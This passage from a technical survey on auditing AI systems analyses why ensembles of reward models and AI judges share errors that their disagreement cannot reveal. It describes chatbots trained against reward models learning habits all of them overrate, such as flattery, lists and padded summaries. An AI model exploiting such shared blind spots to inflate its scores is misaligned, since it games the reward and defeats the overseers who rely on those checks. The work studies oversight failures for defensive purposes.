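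Training probably explains part of the difference. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to make models attempt every question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that rewarding models for expressing uncertainty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The guessing rate still matters to an auditor who sees only the text, because a guess, unlike a refusal, looks like any other answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) examined how 17 models respond to impossible programming requests, such as those involving software that doesn't exist. In 66% of the cases where a model made something up, it gave no sign of doubt. In 21%, the made-up code also ran without errors and was wrong only in what it claimed to do. A reviewer looking for hedged wording would miss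 these answers. But this too is evidence about what models write, and an estimate based on their probabilities might have flagged some of them.

### Most ordinary errors do come with lower confidence

One argument for uncertainty estimates is that confident errors are a minority. Simhi and colleagues' own results support this. Right answers were more certain than wrong ones overall, and 57 to 91% of the errors in *HACK* fell below the certainty threshold. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* also reports a well-calibrated measure of confidence in seven instruction-tuned models. This measure adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, and the average gap between it and actual accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points.

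More recent models show the same pattern. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested six AI judges that look for several types of hallucination in text. For every judge and every type, confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones better than chance, but only moderately. The two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the others. Most of the remaining judges made 10 to 30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9.

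The benefit can be modest even for the best of these, called clef. It had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 10% of its errors. An auditor who reviewed the other 75% would find 90% of the errors, 1.2 times as many as by reviewing the same number of decisions at random. A smaller review could have a bigger advantage, because the least confident decisions in that 75% may well be wrong more often than the rest.

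*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that wrong answers usually came with lower stated confidence than right ones, though confidence stayed high in many settings. Its results can also be used to check the assumption behind uncertainty estimates that models fail where they lack knowledge. Models chose between two candidates, and the paper sorts the results by whether the model knew both, one or neither. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

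| Model | Error rate, knew both | Error rate, knew one | Share of all errors made when it knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 27.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 6.0% | 27.1% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 36.7% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |

Models made errors 4 to 11 times as often when they had knowledge of only one candidate, as advocates of uncertainty estimates would expect. But they had knowledge of both candidates in most cases, so those cases still produced between a third and four fifths of all errors. Even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would not have caught these errors. Their share may well grow as models learn more, because fewer errors will come from gaps in knowledge.

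*HACK* found that when two models both know the answers, they mostly fail on different questions. A second model might therefore expose some of the first model's confident errors by disagreeing with it.

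## Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that every model shares

A second model can expose the first model's confident errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Afrin and Shihab worked out that when an optimiser chooses among answers scored by an ensemble of reward models, disagreement between the models measures only the part of their error that averaging reduces. It doesn't measure the error they share, which averaging leaves in place.

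### Splitting each error into two parts

Suppose J models score answers on a common scale. Model j's score for an answer is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the part of the error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is the part that belongs to model j alone. If every model overrates long answers, that goes into c. If only one model dislikes bullet points, that goes into its own $u_j$.

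If c and the individual parts $u_j$ are independent with mean zero, and each model's total error has variance σ², the correlation ρ between two models' errors is the fraction of that variance that comes from c. So c has variance ρσ² and each $u_j$ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

Averaging the scores divides the variance of the individual parts by J but leaves c untouched. The variance of the ensemble's mean error is therefore

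$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

To get the disagreement, subtract the mean score from each model's score. Both q and c cancel, which leaves only the gap between $u_j$ and the average of the individual parts. For J independent draws, the average squared gap from their own mean is (J − 1)/J times their variance, so the expected disagreement is

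$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Correlation has opposite effects on the two quantities. For four models with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ensemble with ρ = 0.9 has nearly four times the error variance of the one with ρ = 0, but only a tenth of the disagreement. An auditor who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the less accurate ensemble.

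The last column is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). This number stays below 1/ρ however many models the auditor adds, so an ensemble with ρ = 0.9 is never equivalent to more than 1.11 independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A correlation of 0.9 is high but not absurd. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of 0.41 to 0.83 between different small models making rough estimates of quantities, depending on the set of questions.

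In every row of the table, the error variance and the disagreement add up to 1. This reflects an older identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. For any single answer,

$$(R-q)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-q)^2 - D,$$

where R is the mean score and D the disagreement. Take the essay with scores of 7, 7, 8, 2 and 6, and suppose it deserves a 3. The models' average squared error is 13.4 and the disagreement is 4.4, so the squared error of the mean is 9. For the essay with five 8s that also deserves a 3, the numbers are 25, 0 and 25. Disagreement tells the auditor how much averaging helped, but the auditor still needs the average squared error, and calculating that requires the true quality. Krogh and Vedelsby accordingly proposed combining disagreement with cross-validation, which tests models on labelled examples held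 out from training.

### When disagreement can still point to errors

The formulas compare whole ensembles, but an auditor usually wants to rank answers scored by one ensemble. Disagreement doesn't help with that either if the individual errors follow a bell curve with the same spread on every answer. By a standard theorem, the spread among the models' errors on an answer is then independent of their mean, so an answer with high disagreement is no more likely than any other to have a badly wrong mean score, even at ρ = 0.

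Disagreement is useful when it varies from input to input. In the apartment example, the models' individual errors are much larger at 600 square metres than at 80, and so is their disagreement. Disagreement will also lead an auditor to shared errors if those tend to be large on the same inputs. That is plausible for unfamiliar inputs, but it is an empirical assumption.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, give a simple case where disagreement fails to reveal a shared error. They trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left and is smooth on the right. On the left, the networks missed the true curve in similar ways, so they disagreed little and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, included this error and was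 therefore too high. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error.

Disagreement can also be high for harmless reasons. For example, one model might score every poem two points lower than the others do. This raises the disagreement on every poem but doesn't change which poem gets the highest mean score.

### The same scores fit different errors

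Perhaps a cleverer statistic than disagreement could recover the shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless the auditor adds assumptions or outside information. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any quantity h that varies from answer to answer.
2. Add h to each answer's true quality, so that q becomes q + h.
3. Subtract h from every model's error on that answer, so that $c + u_j$ becomes $c - h + u_j$.
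4. Add the new quality and the new error. The two h's cancel, so every model's score is the same as before.

Because the scores are the same, so is anything computed from them, including the mean, the disagreement and the correlations between models. (The formal version requires h to average zero over the answers, so that the errors still average zero.) If five models all give an essay an 8, their scores fit equally well whether the essay deserves an 8 or it deserves a 3 and every model overrated it by 5 points. Adding essays or models doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the four steps work for any number of either.

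The same problem arises with yes-or-no answers, but logic can supply some of the missing information. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the auditor knows this without doing the arithmetic. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The auditor can then be certain of 6 of the 10 shared errors.

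In the other 4 cases, at least one of the models accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do so, their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that 6 is the highest number the auditor can be sure of without labels or further assumptions. The check also reveals less about more consistent models, and it can't detect errors in a model that never contradicts itself.

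Another way around the proof is to make assumptions about the structure of the errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors drive the scores, namely quality and shared biases such as a preference for long answers. Under certain conditions, the correlations between judges separate these factors but don't identify which one is quality. By default, the method picks the factor behind the strongest shared variation, so it will pick length if length affects all the judges' scores more than quality does. One suggested remedy is to have people rate a small set of answers, which is again an outside check.

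### Why one noisy outside judge is not enough

An exact outside check, such as running a program's tests, gives the true quality directly, at least if passing the tests is all that matters. For most chatbot answers the auditor has only another imperfect judge, which could be a person or a separate model. Let this judge report q + η, where η is its own error, with variance τ². Measured against this report, the ensemble's mean error appears to be

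$$R - (q + \eta) = \bar e - \eta,$$

where $\bar e$ is the true mean error. The outside judge's error shifts every model's apparent error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like an error that all the models share. If η is independent of the models' errors, the estimated variance of the mean error is too high by τ². Disagreement doesn't change, so it gives no warning of the problem.

Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two outside judges. The auditor calculates the ensemble's apparent error against each of them, multiplies the two results for every answer, and averages the products:

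$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\bar e^2] - \mathbb{E}[\bar e\,\eta_1] - \mathbb{E}[\bar e\,\eta_2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_1\eta_2].$$

If the outside judges' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving only the variance of the ensemble's mean error. In a simulation with four models and ρ = 0.5, that variance was 0.625. With τ² = 1, the estimate was 1.626 using one outside judge and 0.623 using two.

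The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and both outside judges are language models that share all of the ensemble's error c. Then c cancels from both apparent errors, and the estimate is 0.025 instead of 0.925. The auditor would conclude that a very unreliable ensemble was nearly perfect. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside judges that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a held-out model. They warn that two related language models are not independent just because they have different names.

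A reliable guarantee also takes a lot of data. For scores between 0 and 1, the safety margin on the variance estimate is 0.61 with 80 pairs of answers, while the estimated variance was typically about 0.017. Shrinking the margin to that size would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the correction only measures the average size of the ensemble's errors. An auditor can use it to decide whether to trust the ensemble, but not to choose cases for review, because it doesn't identify which answers the ensemble has overrated.

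### What best-of-K selection adds

Error variance describes a typical answer, but best-of-K selection favours answers with unusually large errors. Let $z_k$ be the ensemble's mean error on the k-th of K answers. For any positive number λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The first step uses the fact that the largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum. The second assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve or rarer, in the precise sense that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every λ. For a bell curve, v is simply the variance of the mean error. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, which gives

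$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

At K = 32, the bound is about 1.3 for the ensemble with ρ = 0 and 2.5 for the ensemble with ρ = 0.9. The table below compares the bound with averages calculated for bell-curve errors, assuming true quality also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Four models, best of 32 answers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the expected largest error | 1.32 | 2.53 |
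| Actual average largest error | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Average overrating of the selected answer | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| Average quality lost by not picking the best answer | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Average disagreement on the selected answer | 0.75 | 0.075 |

The selected answer's error is smaller than the largest error because good answers also get high scores. Still, the correlated ensemble overrates the answer it selects by three times as much and loses more than twice as much quality.

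The last row shows that, in this calculation, disagreement is the same on the selected answer as on an average one, whatever the value of K. An auditor therefore cannot count on disagreement to rise as optimisation begins to exploit the models. It would rise if the optimiser moved towards answers on which the models' individual errors are larger, but the shared error contributes nothing to it.

The cautious scoring rules that Coste and colleagues tested don't remove the shared error, c, either. The worst-case score equals q + c plus the lowest individual part, and the penalised mean equals q + c plus the average individual part, minus a penalty that doesn't depend on c. An optimiser that finds answers with a large c therefore gets the full benefit under either rule.

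### Where the bound fails

The variance can safely replace v in the bound only if very large errors are rare enough. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes every model overrate it by 100 points, and the models judge all other answers correctly. The variance of the mean error is about 10. Using that as v gives a bound of about 12 for K = 1,000, but the search has a 63% chance of finding the phrase, so the expected largest error is about 63. An auditor who estimated the variance from a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss the phrase and estimate a variance of zero.

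Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality, then answers selected for ever higher scores end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the same selection makes quality grow without limit. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring but only indirect evidence about those models' errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality.

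Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong on one question in four, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and found that 67 real models all failed the same maths problems more than twice as often as predicted from their pairwise correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, add that the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse, if the new errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the judges.

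In adaptive search, each new answer depends on the scores of earlier ones. Afrin and Shihab show that the bound still holds in this case if, given the earlier answers and scores, the error on the next answer still averages zero and has equally light tails. Learning from the scores tends to break this condition. Suppose a chatbot learns during training that flattery adds 2 points to every model's score without improving the answer. It then flatters in every answer, so its errors average 2 instead of 0, and even a single answer (K = 1, where the bound is zero) is overrated by 2 points on average. Afrin and Shihab therefore don't extend the guarantee to unrestricted training of a chatbot against its reward models. The same objection applies to an attacker such as Adv-RM, which is trained to find a reward model's mistakes. Outside checks on ordinary answers would not reveal this shift in the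 errors, so the auditor has to repeat the checks on the answers that the search currently produces.

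## Tests of ensembles on reward models and panels of AI judges

This blind spot matters more if real models share more of their errors. The two best-known studies of reward models, from 2022 and 2023, used models far weaker than today's, so they are mostly of historical interest, but they identified one source of shared error that still matters. The more recent evidence comes from language models answering exam questions, panels of AI judges, and newer reward models.

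### An ensemble built from one language model

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement could identify the comparisons of Reddit summaries worth labelling. They made several copies of one small language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it on its own random half of the labelled comparisons. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most did no better than choosing at random. Neither did choosing the one with the lowest confidence or using a form of Thompson sampling.

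This doesn't prove that disagreement is a poor guide to error, because all the comparisons might have been about equally informative, or picking the largest variance might have been a bad way to use a good estimate. To find out, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. For every pair of summaries, this "oracle" gave a probability that the first was better, and the researchers used these probabilities to draw random labels for training the ensemble. They could then calculate exactly how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's probability, and check whether the distance was larger where the members disagreed more.

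The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so this is another case of good calibration without a good ranking of errors.

A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is disappointing but still of some use to an auditor. If the two are related like quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, reviewing the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would catch about 25% of the worst 10% of errors, compared with 10% for a random review of the same size.

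Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one language model. Fine-tuning changes that model relatively little, so the copies may keep many of its mistakes. They didn't test this explanation, and they studied only one task. They also suggested that thousands of members might be enough, since the correlation rose with the size of the ensemble. That seems optimistic, because adding members would not reveal an error they all share.

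### Different pretraining helped, but some bad habits survived

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation by varying pretraining, a language model's initial training on general text. They pretrained five models with the same design but different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

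The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they differed when one of them was used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. At the largest model size, the model that picked the summary scored it far above an average one. On average, this gain was 89% as large when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. An auditor who compared only models from one run would therefore have missed much of the overrating.

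The researchers next compared ensembles of five. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer beat an answer from the original chatbot.

| Reward models (3 billion parameters, mean score) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five with different fine-tuning | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |

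On summaries, an ensemble of models with different pretraining cut the share of losses from 14.7% for a single model to 10.0%. A larger reward model judged which answer was better, but it had learned from the same human data and so may have shared some of the errors. The researchers repeated the comparison with Google's PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. Both types of ensemble again beat single models, but the advantage of different pretraining was statistically significant only for summaries.

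Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that different pretraining hadn't removed. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After training against the ensemble with different pretraining, the chatbot used lists in about half its answers. Chatbots trained to write summaries learned to write twice as much and to copy passages twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

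Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members of the ensemble rewarded these habits. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because only three of the five members, when used alone, produced a chatbot whose answers were about 50% lists. But the ensemble's score was the mean of its members' scores, so high scores from three members could be enough to encourage lists. The researchers explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way, as if all ten apartment-price models had extended the same straight line to 600 square metres.

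During this training, the reward models' rankings of the chatbot's answers on summaries became less similar, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Advocates of uncertainty estimates expect this kind of rising disagreement as a warning, but it would not have singled out the habits that all the reward models scored highly.

### Language models from different companies share mistakes

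In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Using multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
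| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would often give the same one. But whatever the reason two models give the same wrong answer, an auditor who uses one to check the other will see them agree.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. On Helm, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the pair chose the same wrong answer about 5.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models,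 using a measure that accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer. Part of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models all give the same correct answer, and the test counts it as a shared mistake.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that one model gives another. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it grades answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 18. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, it will accept the 58 shared right answers and about 11 wrong ones, giving the model a score of 69% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they plotted on Helm tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company.

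Chen (June 2026) ran the most recent large comparison, with 67 models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, since it would be surprising if no model this strong could solve them. Chen had already corrected an earlier grader that misjudged long answers.

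In other tests, all the models failed the same 7.9% of coding tasks and the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions that required a written answer. Multiple-choice versions can hide such shared failures, because when many models guess, at least one will usually pick the right option.

More hopefully for auditors, Chen's results also imply that reviewing every disagreement in a pool of 15 models would have caught at least 57% of the best model's errors on a mixed set of questions. The best model answered 7.7% of the questions wrongly, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. On the remaining 4.4%, at least one other model had the right answer and so disagreed with the best one. On a harder set, where the best model was wrong on 15% of questions and all the models on 3%, the review would have caught at least 80%. Such a review would have been long, though, because one weak model is enough to create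 a disagreement when the best model is right.

Someone would still have to work out which model was right. Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible improvement over always using the best model, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

### What a panel of nine judges missed

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports enough data to calculate what an auditor would gain from reviewing the cases where the judges disagree. Nine language models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct.

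The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges' votes by their accuracy hardly helped.

| Judges' answers | Pairs | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine the same | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| Some disagreement | 681 | 251 | 37% |

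The panel was wrong four times as often when its members disagreed as when they agreed. An auditor who reviewed all 681 disputed pairs would have found 90% of the panel's errors. But those pairs were 68% of the total, so the auditor would have found only 1.3 times as many errors as a random review of the same size. A smaller review that started with the most evenly split votes might improve more on random review.

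The 29 unanimous errors are the more serious problem, because a review of disagreements would not find them. They made up 9% of the unanimous pairs, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent. Reasonable people may differ on some of these sentences, but the judges' errors remained strongly correlated even on pairs where at least 80% of the people had agreed.

The panel did little better on a task closer to what reward models do. When the nine judges judged which of two chatbot answers was better, they were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, although an auditor would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

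### Four reward models worth about one and a half

Afrin and Shihab measured shared error in reward models that people use. Their largest ensemble in this test combined two versions of one small reward model with two larger models from other families. The ensemble scored answers from two small chatbots, and they used a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, as a proxy for true quality. The four models were equivalent to 1.56 independent models on one chatbot's answers and 1.49 on the other's. The pairs they tested from a single family were equivalent to only 1.09 to 1.16.

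These numbers depend heavily on the Llama model, because its own errors look like errors that all four reward models share. For the first chatbot, the four models' average error variance was about 1.70 and the variance of their mean error was 1.09, which gives the ratio of 1.56. If the Llama model's independent errors had a variance of 0.5, the corrected variances would be 1.20 and 0.59, and the ensemble would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent models. If the Llama model instead shares errors with the ensemble, the true number could be lower than 1.56.

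A separate test by Afrin and Shihab gives good reason to doubt such stand-ins. They compared two outside reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended ones. On open-ended questions, the answers one model scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other, so at least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality there.

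Better uncertainty estimates might compensate for using similar models, but there is little evidence for this. All four methods in *RewardUQ* start from a single pretrained language model. Two of them keep that model fixed and train only a small addition to it, which in one case is an ensemble of 20 small networks. These two benefited most from starting with a model already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. *RewardUQ* didn't test whether using several different starting models would be better. It also used a fixed benchmark and no optimisation, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would remain useful on answers from a chatbot that had learned to exploit the reward model.

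### Ensembles still reduce over-optimisation

Defenders of ensembles can reply that an ensemble is worth using even if it misses some shared errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, true quality, as judged by the larger reward model, began to fall most often when the chatbot trained against a single reward model. It fell less often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members had different pretraining, it fell only with the smallest reward models. PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's did, but they also favoured the ensembles over single models. These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a model instead of from people.

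Afrin and Shihab found a similar benefit in 2026. When a program used reward models to choose among 32 answers, using four models instead of one reduced the average overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one chatbot and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first chatbot and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. These results also rely on the Llama model to measure quality.

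A test on school maths problems avoids that weakness because each answer is either right or wrong. Five reward models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct on about 37% of the problems, but the ensemble picked a correct one on only 10%.

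The rule for combining scores seems to matter less than having several models. On these maths problems, neither the worst-case score nor a penalty for disagreement selected measurably better answers than the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between such rules. An auditor who wants better protection should probably focus on finding models that make different errors.

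### Which differences between models help

Varying the pretraining is the best-supported way to make reward models usefully diverse, because Eisenstein and colleagues varied it while keeping the design and fine-tuning data the same. Varying only the fine-tuning helped less. In Gleave and Irving's test, training each ensemble member on its own random half of the data made no significant difference to how well disagreement tracked error.

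Buying models from different companies helps surprisingly little. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, pairs of sentences (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 15 models, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 15 models, harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In the first of these tests, the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult comparisons, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges to 1.93. Some of that drop came from having seven judges instead of nine, but seven judges with the original average correlation would still have been equivalent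 to 2.09.

Changing how the judges work didn't help either. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the judges' output left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.17 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where model designs are public, Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points, while sharing a company raised it by 6.6 points. Chen also reports that a mixed ensemble with less correlated errors beats repeated answers from one model when the models are about equally good, but adding a weaker model for variety can lower the ensemble's accuracy. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the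 panel's majority vote more accurate.

Adding a person to a panel may contribute more independent judgement than adding another model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on three sets of language questions, while the nine AI judges are worth 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison favours people because the answer chosen by most of the same annotators was treated as correct, even if most of them had made the same mistake.

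## Comparisons of search methods under the same labelling budget

Human judgement is expensive, so comparing search methods fairly means giving each one the same pool of cases and the same number of human labels, then seeing what each finds. Researchers first studied this for confident errors in text and image classifiers.

### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game that paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One classifier looked for hate speech, so that advertisers could avoid it. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, an auditor who inspects random pages needs about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the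 classifier flagged as hateful.

Players earned a cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had got wrong. In an early version, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for finding hateful pages that the classifier had missed, and the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

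Of the hate-speech submissions, 27% were errors, compared with 9% of pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of confidence. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that players found. This isn't quite an equal-budget comparison, because players could search the whole web and the count leaves out their unsuccessful searches. Attenberg and colleagues also concede that sampling only low-confidence pages would find the most errors, but they were looking for errors that the classifier's confidence gives no reason to expect.

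The errors the players found seemed to form patterns, because a new model trained on some of them could classify the rest fairly accurately. The same model did poorly on the errors from the banded sample, so the two methods had probably found different kinds of error.

### Learning which groups contain confident errors

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, replaced the players with an algorithm. It starts with a pool of cases that the classifier put in one class with more than 65% confidence. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and requests a label for one random case from each group. After that, a bandit algorithm always draws the next case from the group i with the largest value of

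$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the group's average payoff so far (errors found minus the cost of labels), $N_i$ is the number of labels spent on the group and N is the total. (The full version gives less weight to older results as a group runs out of cases.) The second term stands for the auditor's uncertainty about the group, and it keeps the algorithm from giving up on a group after one unlucky draw.

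In one test, a classifier was trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to go by colour, so it confidently classified white dogs as cats. The search algorithm requested many labels for the groups containing white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few for white cats. Allowed to label 20% of the pool, it earned a total reward closer to the best achievable than did random choice, picking the least confident cases, or two methods that pick cases unlike the training data.

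Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster in certain parts of the data instead of occurring at random, and that the available features distinguish those parts from the rest. If either assumption fails, the algorithm can do no better than blind search. The experiments were a fairly easy test of the first assumption, because in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the errors by leaving whole subgroups out of the training data.

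### Errors found divided by errors expected

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected that such a search may reveal nothing new. If a calibrated classifier gives 50 answers at 70% confidence, about 15 of them are wrong, and an auditor who finds those 15 has only confirmed what the confidence already implied. They proposed scoring a search by the ratio

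$$\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum (1 - \text{confidence})},$$

where the sum covers every case that a person labelled. A ratio of 1 means that errors turned up at the expected rate.

A search can score above 1 even if the classifier is calibrated overall. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures with 95% confidence and gets 50 wrong. Of those 50 errors, 40 are among 100 pictures of pale dogs. A search that picks only the pale dogs finds 40 errors where the confidence implies 5, a ratio of 8. The ratio on the other 900 pictures is about 0.2. The ratio therefore measures how much a search adds to the information in the confidence.

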